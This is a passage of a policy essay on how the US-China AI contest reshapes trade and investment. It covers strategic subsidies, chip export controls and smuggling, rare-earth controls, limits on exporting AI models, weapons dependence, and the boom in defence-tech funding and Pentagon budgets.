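The American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye have long been more optimistic about such networks. They expect dependence to run in both directions and lopsided networks to even out as other countries fill the gaps. That could well happen with chips, but it might take longer than a race in AI or missiles lasts.

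### Subsidies and the two aircraft makers

A government can also help its own companies win a market. In two papers from the 1980s, the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that this can make a country richer at another's expense. Krugman (1987) explains their idea with a made-up example in *Is Free Trade Passé?*. Boeing and Airbus can each build a new airliner, and all the customers are in other countries. If both build it, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 100. Boeing has a head start and commits first, so Airbus stays out.

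Now suppose that Europe promises Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, before Boeing decides whether to build. Airbus will make 5 if Boeing also builds and 110 if Boeing doesn't, so Airbus builds either way. Boeing would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out. Europe pays 10 and Airbus gains 110, which leaves Europe 100 better off.

But America can also promise Boeing 10, and then both companies build. Each makes a profit of 5, but each government has paid 10, so each country loses 5. The table shows the results after subtracting the subsidies. The last two columns add 20 for any country that has its own producer, to represent the value of not depending on a foreign supplier in a war.

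| Who subsidises | Who builds | America's gain | Europe's gain | America's gain with security value | Europe's gain with security value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Boeing | 100 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Europe | Airbus | 0 | 100 | 0 | 120 |
| America | Boeing | 100 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Both | Both | −5 | −5 | 15 | 15 |

If only money matters, a government that sees its rival firmly committed to a subsidy should give up, because 0 is better than −5. But if having its own producer is worth more than 5, it should subsidise anyway. Both governments will therefore pay, although the two countries together make 110 less than they would with a single producer. Chan similarly argues that in AI, wasting money on surplus data centres and duplicated research is worthwhile if a government expects to lose more by falling behind.

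Krugman doubted that governments could use the theory well. They don't know the real payoffs, and new companies may enter the market and drive down profits. A subsidised industry also draws engineers and money from other industries that might have used them better. Krugman gave the real example of European telephone equipment, where each government bought from its own companies and none of them grew large enough to be efficient. European countries that each insist on building their own missiles have the same problem.

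Krugman also points out that protecting a company's home market can have the same effect as a subsidy, and may even help the company export. An export control can give a rival country's companies that protection. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, Huawei loses its strongest competitor there without China having to impose a tariff.

### American controls on chips

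The American controls are meant to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run advanced AI, for both military and civilian purposes. They began in October 2022, and successive administrations have changed them repeatedly.

| Date | Change | Effect on Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
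| October 2023 | Controls cover Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule creates a worldwide licensing system | Tighter on paper |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it won't enforce the rule | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials review sales of H200-class chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Sales to five more countries need a licence, and Chinese companies face limits on renting chips abroad | Tighter |

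The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limits sales of a chip to China to half of what the maker ships to American users, among other conditions. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and officials approved 879,000. Of those approved, 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with links to China's military.

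Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. In July an official told Congress there had been "very few" shipments, and several large Chinese internet companies have reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping them. The American conditions may have deterred buyers, or Beijing may have wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. The approvals are therefore a poor measure of how much computing power China gained.

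Smuggling probably brought in far more. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. In November 2023, three weeks after the controls tightened, a newly formed Singaporean company took over Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers then and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, yet other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he hadn't known of any diversion at the time, and nobody has established how many chips reached China.

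Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H200s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

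Those countries bear some of the cost. A former Malaysian deputy trade minister expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres across south-east Asia (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*). American-owned companies can avoid the new licence requirement for the five countries if the exporter reports the sale, but a Malaysian company building the same data centre needs a licence. The security rule therefore also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

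The main cost to the United States is lost sales. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 per cent, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small news site. This shift gives Chinese makers more revenue to spend on their next chips and leaves Nvidia with less from China to spend on its own.

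This is weaker evidence that the controls backfired than it looks, because China has so little of the world's AI computing power that a large share of its market is still a small amount of computing. The requests for 3.4 million American chips also suggest that Chinese ones are not yet good or plentiful enough, although buyers may ask for more than they need when they expect to be refused. The controls have probably slowed China and encouraged it to replace American chips with its own, but nobody can say how many months of the gap between American and Chinese models they explain.

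For weapons, the controls should matter most where AI agents design parts and run factories, because that takes a great deal of computing. They do much less to stop China from putting AI into drones, which can use far weaker processors. Sytsma's simulations suggest that if AI can improve itself, even strong restrictions on hardware would rarely prevent a runaway lead.

McGuire, a former American official who favours tighter controls, expects Congress to strengthen them by the end of 2026. One bill would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Another would stop ASML from selling China its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the most advanced that China can still buy, though not ASML's best. If it works, the machine ban could do more than a chip ban to stop China from substituting its own chips, because Chinese companies need the machines to make them.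 But ASML, a Dutch company, would lose sales and so bear much of the expense of an American policy.

### China's controls on rare earths

In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and some foreign car plants had to stop work. In October 2025 China announced much wider rules. These would have covered foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, and China would generally have refused licences to foreign armed forces.

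After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China suspended that month's rules for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China's magnet exports bring in only a few billion dollars a year, about a thousandth of its total exports, yet the threat to stop them helped win a concession on American technology. Hirschman's theory explains this because it ties leverage to how hard goods are to replace, not to how much they cost.

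The controls have also encouraged other countries to find new suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the American producer MP Materials a minimum price of almost twice the market rate for the two rare earths most used in magnets. Without that guarantee, Chinese producers could cut their prices and bankrupt a new American plant. Japan's experience suggests that diversification takes many years. After China interrupted shipments during a dispute in 2010, Japan helped finance an Australian producer, and China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports eventually fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

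China could lose its power over magnets more permanently than the United States could lose its power over chips. Chip designs improve every year or two, so a country that learns to make today's best chip may still be behind when production starts. Magnets change much more slowly, so China's threat to withhold supplies will be much weaker once other countries have enough refineries and magnet plants and are willing to pay to keep them open. China therefore has a reason to use the threat sparingly.

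### Limits on AI models

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The proposal would exempt technology already public through research papers or open-source releases, and would offer simpler licensing for future open-source exports. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain free to export and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

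The list would probably keep the most valuable models and know-how on servers that Chinese companies control. A foreign factory could still use a Chinese model over the internet, but the Chinese company could see how the factory used it and could cut off its access. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon and chokepoint effects. China would lose sales to customers who want to run a model on their own computers, surely including arms makers. The list is still a draft, so it is too early to say whether it will slow anyone. Until the final version takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

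In a report on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using them. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

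A ban would keep China from gaining influence over American industry, but it wouldn't deny China any technology. It might also slow American factories down. A small submarine supplier would have to pay more for a leading American model or use a weaker one, while its Chinese counterpart could still use the cheap model.

Companies also depend less on China for open-weight models than for magnets, because they can keep using a model they already have even if China never releases another. The stronger argument for keeping Chinese models out of weapons work is that their makers could have deliberately hidden weaknesses in them. That is a reason to restrict their use in missile software, but there is little reason to restrict it in a holiday-booking service.

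Open-weight models matter more to countries that can't build a leading model. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that only the United States and China can realistically secure every part of the AI supply chain. Späth thinks other countries should choose whom to depend on, spread the risk and bargain over the terms, because they can get AI that is good enough for most strategic purposes without leading the field. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) agrees that treating AI as an arms race harms these countries, because it makes their decisions about AI look like choosing sides. It also notes that the world economy has barely deglobalised, despite talk of protectionism. So far the contest has changed trade in a few strategic goods far more than trade as a whole.

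### Cheaper weapons for sale

If AI gave one country a large cost advantage in weapons, other countries would have to decide whether to buy from it. Suppose country C can afford to build 1,000 missiles. Country A used to sell missiles for half of C's production cost, so C could have bought 2,000 for the same money. AI now lets A charge an eighth of C's production cost, so C can buy 8,000.

A might refuse to support the missiles when C needs them. If unsupported missiles are useless, then before the price cut C would have expected more working missiles from its own factories if it thought the chance of refusal was above 50 per cent. After the cut, the chance would have to be above 87.5 per cent. A large cost advantage could therefore persuade many countries to accept a dependence they would once have rejected. But C would probably not rely on averages, since having no working missiles in a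 war could be fatal. If it spent half its money on each kind, it would get 4,000 imported missiles and still have 500 of its own if A refused support.

A might not lower its prices that far. If C's only alternative is to build its own missiles, A can charge slightly less than that would cost C and profit from the gap between that price and its own costs. Selling more cheaply would gain A more influence, just as Germany gained influence by overpaying for Balkan crops. Exporting more would also lower A's costs as it gained production experience, making missiles cheaper for its own armed forces. But in a crisis A would want its factories to supply its own forces first, and foreign buyers might have to wait years.

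Software makes buyers more dependent than spare parts do. A country can use a tank for years after its supplier stops helping if it has stored enough parts. But a drone that misses a few updates may soon be easy to jam or shoot down. The supplier may also learn a lot about the buyer's forces through the software. Several countries that fly the F-35 worried that its maintenance software was sending the United States too much information about their operations, and the software's developers had to add a way to withhold some of it.

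When suppliers refuse to cooperate, a country may turn to its own industry, as Turkey has. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. In 2020 Canada suspended sales of the cameras that Turkey put on its Bayraktar TB2 drones, and Turkey switched to a camera from a Turkish company. Turkey now sells drones around the world, but it is still developing its own stealth fighter, and the first versions rely on American engines.

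Refusing to sell can also help a competitor. China sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates after the United States declined to. The United States still supplied 43 per cent of the world's exports of major weapons in 2020–24, compared with about 6 per cent for China, according to SIPRI. China's advantage in small, cheap machines could narrow that gap, especially if buyers care more about price than about which great power they depend on.

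Many countries may not need to depend on either for simple drones. Ukraine has more than 200 companies involved in making drones that use AI, according to Späth, and other countries can combine open-weight models with commercial parts, although many of those parts come from China. Fighters and missile interceptors are much harder to build at home. AI has also done least so far to reduce their cost, so a leader in AI may offer its largest discounts on weapons its customers can make themselves.

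## How does the contest redirect investment?

Countries that don't want to depend on a rival's chips, magnets or weapons have to pay for their own. Investors and governments committed record sums to defence technology in 2025 and 2026, but most of the money going into AI still comes from companies that expect civilian customers. The largest American technology companies spent at least $300 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House. That is about six times the highest estimate of venture investment in defence technology that year.

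### Private investors

Estimates of venture investment in defence technology vary widely because research firms disagree about which companies to count. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports figures from two of them. PitchBook counted $49.1 billion of venture deals in 2025, up from $27.2 billion in 2024, while CB Insights counted $17.9 billion, up from $7.3 billion. Both totals include dual-use companies, some of which sell mainly to civilians.

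Venture investment in defence technology grew faster in 2026. Garfinkle's *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (2026) reports that investors put $37.9 billion into 269 deals in the third quarter alone, more than three-quarters of PitchBook's total for all of 2025. European defence technology companies had raised a record $7.4 billion by early October, or 11.1 per cent of all European venture investment, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026). Private-equity firms, which mostly buy established companies, became more cautious. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Aerospace & Defense Report* (2026) puts their deals in the sector at $77.1 billion in 2025 and $17.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

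Military rivalry explains part of the boom, which Ruitenberg attributes to rising military budgets and the war in Ukraine, where drones and AI proved useful in combat. But Mina Faltas of Washington Harbour Partners, an investor Garfinkle interviewed, says AI has made ordinary software companies look like a poor investment, so people who used to buy them are moving into robotics, energy, space and defence, often without knowing much about these fields. Another investor, Aidan Madigan-Curtis, says some of these "tourist investors" care more about who else has invested than about what a company can do.

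Early-stage defence companies have sold shares at valuations of 17 to 50 times their yearly revenue. If investors eventually value such a company at twice its revenue, that revenue must grow 8.5-fold to 25-fold for the early investors to break even. Anduril's valuation of $30.5 billion in June 2025 was about 15 times the arms revenue that SIPRI recorded for the company that year. Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens calls the prices of mid-stage defence companies "completely disconnected from reality".

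### The Pentagon's budget request

These prices make sense only if governments are about to order far more. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for defence, about 42 per cent more than the year before. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of this depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority.

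The table draws on the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) and the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), both from the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The AI figures come from the trade publication MeriTalk.

| What the administration requested | Amount | Share of the $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, counter-drone weapons and other autonomous systems | $74.2 billion | 4.9% |
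| AI and joint command systems | $58.5 billion | 3.9% |
| Part of the AI request for a "sovereign AI arsenal", built over several years | $46 billion | 3.1% |
| Defence industrial base | $113.1 billion | 7.5% |
| Part of the industrial base request for critical minerals, such as rare earths | $48.7 billion | 3.2% |

The Pentagon requested slightly more money for minerals than for its AI arsenal. Its officials evidently don't expect better software to make up for missing materials.

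The sharpest increase, more than 240-fold, was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones. It started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request would give it $54.6 billion, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. Breaking Defense (2026) describes the group as the replacement for Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drone programme.

Congress may not provide most of this. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the administration put money for drones and AI in the part of the request that needs a separate bill. Novelly (2026) reports in *‘A terrible risk’* that by June, senators who write the defence budget doubted such a bill would pass. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its bill from November, lists an extra $3 billion for the drone group, about 5 per cent of the request. If the group gets only that, many companies will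 have raised money for a market that doesn't yet exist.

The committee was much more generous with missiles, offering $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts covering nine types. The administration had asked for $7 billion to buy 1,636 of the latest Patriot interceptors, about two and a half times annual production. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* attributes the higher spending to the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, to technological changes in warfare, and to the munitions shortage that American operations in 2026 exposed.

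### Governments as lenders and owners

The Pentagon also wants to lend to companies and buy stakes in them. It requested $20 billion for its Office of Strategic Capital to support up to $200 billion in loans to companies that make important goods or could relieve shortages. If the $20 billion had to support all of those loans, it would cover losses of ten cents on each dollar lent.

A new National Security Investment Fund would start with $1 billion and fund itself from its profits and sales of government assets. It could invest in minerals, energy, factories and AI hardware. The plan describes ownership stakes as a way to "build and own" domestic industries. Money that doesn't need to earn a quick profit could help a magnet refinery, which private investors may consider too risky. A stake also gives taxpayers some of the profit if the refinery succeeds.

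But the Pentagon would then be both a customer and a part-owner. If it owned 10 per cent of one missile maker and a rival offered a better missile for less, officials who chose the rival would reduce the value of the Pentagon's investment. If private investors expected officials to protect that investment, the rival would struggle to raise money, even if officials intended to be fair. At $1 billion, the fund is too small to have this effect across the arms industry, but it could matter in a market with only two or three suppliers.

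Foreign ownership causes a different problem. Governments can screen foreign investment and block deals they think endanger security. PitchBook's *Defense Tech* reports that deals with at least one foreign investor made up 98 per cent of the value of European defence venture deals in the first half of 2026, although foreigners supplied a smaller share of the money. Very strict screening could disrupt almost the entire market. A European government therefore has to decide whether a drone company with some American owners is better than one that never raises enough money to build a factory.

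### National AI programmes and local suppliers

China's government funds a much larger share of its country's AI than other governments do. The state provided about $56 billion of the estimated $98 billion invested in Chinese AI in 2025, according to Bego. Japan subsidises domestic cloud computing and AI companies, and in 2026 it made dual-use research a government funding priority. India started a technology fund in 2025 and expanded a programme for defence start-ups. Vietnam supports a large domestic company, FPT, but works with foreign partners too, as the Bennett School notes.

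Most countries can't afford to build everything themselves. Before the current boom, the Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* called Britain's AI budget of about £500 million over two years "grossly insufficient" without a lot of private money. The largest American technology companies now spend more than that on AI infrastructure in a day.

Governments can also help local companies by buying from them. The Dutch defence ministry announced in April 2026 that it would build its own cloud for secret data, to rely less on American suppliers. Three American companies have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and 86 per cent of Europeans polled in March 2026 thought the United States might suddenly cut off important technology. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has warned, however, that Washington would take a negative view of any European tender that excluded American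 companies.

Bego calls the extra cost of a local supplier the "sovereignty premium". It works like insurance. Suppose a foreign service costs 100 a year, a local one costs 130, and losing the foreign one would cause 1,000 in damage. The local service is worth buying if the chance of being cut off is above 3 per cent a year. If the local service is also much worse, the chance has to be higher to justify buying it. European countries have already shown they will accept a weaker product. Orders for the satellite company Eutelsat grew in 2025, although its American competitor, Starlink, had a far more mature network.

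### Bego's case for a more divided AI industry

Bego thinks that defence spending and the wish for national control could help other countries catch up in AI, which many people expect the United States or China to dominate. Bego distinguishes three races: to build the most advanced AI, to spread AI through the economy, and to find new uses for it. Smaller countries have little chance in the first. In 2025 American companies received 75 per cent of the world's venture investment in AI, against 6 per cent for the European Union and 5 per cent each for Britain and China. But Bego thinks smaller countries could do well in the other two races, for four reasons.

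Armed forces can be a young company's first large customer. The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as ten years earlier. Defence orders can help a company grow without moving to America to raise money, and several such companies in one city will attract engineers and investors who later build or fund civilian products.

Combat experience can matter more than research budgets. Ukraine has sent drone experts to help Gulf states defend themselves against Iran. Israel, which also uses AI heavily in combat, ranks seventh in the world in AI by one index, but 29th in economic output.

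Distrust of American and Chinese companies should create customers for new suppliers. Foreign buyers already worry that Beijing will use Chinese companies to put pressure on them, and they may worry about Washington in the same way as American AI companies work more closely with the Pentagon.

Finally, if AI companies fell in value, expensive research could become less attractive and cheap open models more attractive. Deutsche Bank estimated in 2025 that by 2028 the largest AI companies would be about $800 billion short of what they needed to recover their investments. After a crash, countries that had invested less could hire unemployed engineers and buy computing power cheaply. They would have to buy quickly, because AI chips lose value fast.

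The funding figures only partly support this. According to CB Insights figures cited in Ruitenberg, investment in American defence start-ups almost tripled in 2025, to $14.2 billion, while investment in European ones rose by 38 per cent, to $2.48 billion. American investment went from just under three times Europe's to almost six times. Europe had 100 deals and America 155, but the average deal was worth about $25 million in Europe and about $92 million in America. European start-ups did much better in 2026, but so did defence start-ups generally.

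A crash might also strengthen the leaders. Bego accepts that the largest companies could buy weaker competitors, and that governments might support AI companies they consider too important to fail. If the US government kept American developers spending after private investors pulled out, a crash might not reduce the American lead.

### If one country pulls ahead

Bego's forecast covers about the next year and assumes fairly steady technical progress. It excludes AGI because experts disagree on what it would mean, it could cause so much upheaval, and Bego considers it hypothetical and at least several years away. Bego also doesn't assess how well AI weapons work, and describes the paper's conclusions as speculative.

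Leaving out AGI removes most of the disagreement with people who expect one dominant country. Aschenbrenner's case depends on superintelligence, and nearly all of the hundredfold gaps in Sytsma's simulations occurred when AI improved itself. If progress is steady, a country can accept a slightly older local model in return for control over it. If AI made growth extremely fast, a delay of a few months could leave that country far behind.

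The Council on Geostrategy is more pessimistic about followers, even without AGI. It argues that a country with older methods of production could once keep up by using more capital and labour, but innovation is now too fast for that. Later evidence counts against so strong a claim. Ukraine builds accurate drones with tiny AI models, and China's best models are only months behind American ones. But this doesn't make Bego right about middle powers, because China has an enormous industrial base and a government that will spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, and no European country has both.

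### What the money could have done instead

Defence start-ups took little venture capital from other companies in 2025. By CB Insights' figures, they received less than 4 per cent of the $469.3 billion that investors put into private companies, and funding for all other companies still rose by about 45 per cent. The effect could be larger in Europe in 2026, where defence technology is taking 11 per cent of funding. Diverting money from software companies that AI is about to make obsolete also does less harm than diverting it from a promising maker of medical equipment.

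A shortage of engineers may be a more serious problem than a shortage of money, because a country can raise money faster than it can train people. Suppose a government pays for another $10 billion of defence research. If companies hire half the engineers from civilian projects, and those projects then stop, total research rises by only $5 billion. If the supply of engineers is fixed, total research may not rise at all, and the government will mostly be paying higher salaries.

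Building the same thing in several countries adds another cost. If four countries each build a quarter of the missiles that one plant could have built, each plant's cumulative output doubles two fewer times. If each doubling cuts the cost per missile by 15 per cent, every missile costs about 38 per cent more. Duplication inside one country has the same drawback. America's two builders of nuclear submarines each make different parts of the Virginia class, and the Department of War wants to fund changes that would let each yard make most of them. This should add capacity and competition, and one damaged yard could no longer stop the whole programme, but the yards would lose some of the benefit of specialising.

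Governments can also protect a company long after it has stopped being useful. They rarely define "strategic", so any company in trouble has a reason to call itself strategic. Bego expects governments to come under pressure to relax rules for such companies or rescue them. Britain may already be making a milder version of this mistake. The Bennett School points out that the British government has chosen AI as an industry for domestic companies to grow in, while signalling that it will be less strict with the dominant technology companies they compete against.

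Large AI developers would be the most expensive to rescue. Bego cites projections that the leading American technology companies will spend as much as $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. The Pentagon's entire request for AI and joint command systems is about a twelfth of that. Military customers can't replace civilian ones at this scale, so a government that wanted to keep the spending going would have to pay for data centres directly. It might do so if it believed a rival would otherwise win.

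### Can defence spending create civilian industries?

Silicon Valley grew partly on Cold War military contracts, and semiconductors, GPS and the internet all came out of government work. A military customer can help a new industry by paying high prices for early products that no civilian would buy. As companies gain production experience, their costs fall until civilians can afford the product too. More recently, defence and civilian technology have grown together in South Korea and Israel.

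People also remember these successes more than failures such as the Pentagon's trouble with the programming language Ada, so arguments for a larger defence budget tend to leave the failures out. South Korea and Israel have faced a serious military threat for decades, so their experience may not apply to a country that raises spending for a few years. The successes also don't show what the same engineers would have invented without military contracts. A better test would compare similar industries in which defence research rose for reasons unrelated to their commercial prospects, then check whether private companies increased or cut their own research spending.

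Military spending is also less likely to benefit civilian industry in AI than it was in early semiconductors, because civilian companies already lead in AI and armed forces buy from them. The Senate Appropriations Committee would provide $203 billion for military research, development and testing, but much of that work is on particular weapons. Tests of one missile's guidance system are unlikely to help a hospital or a car maker, especially if the results are secret.

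Defence money could do more for civilian manufacturing. PitchBook's analyst Ali Javaheri told Ruitenberg that defence start-ups would now compete on how much they can produce, and would invest in robotics and better manufacturing software as well as new factories. Other industries could use those tools, along with much of what the Pentagon's minerals programme would pay for, since the more than 50 materials on its list have thousands of commercial uses. If a defence contract keeps a new magnet plant open while its workers learn the job, the plant can later sell to makers of electric cars. Those civilian orders would also lower the cost of magnets for future missiles.
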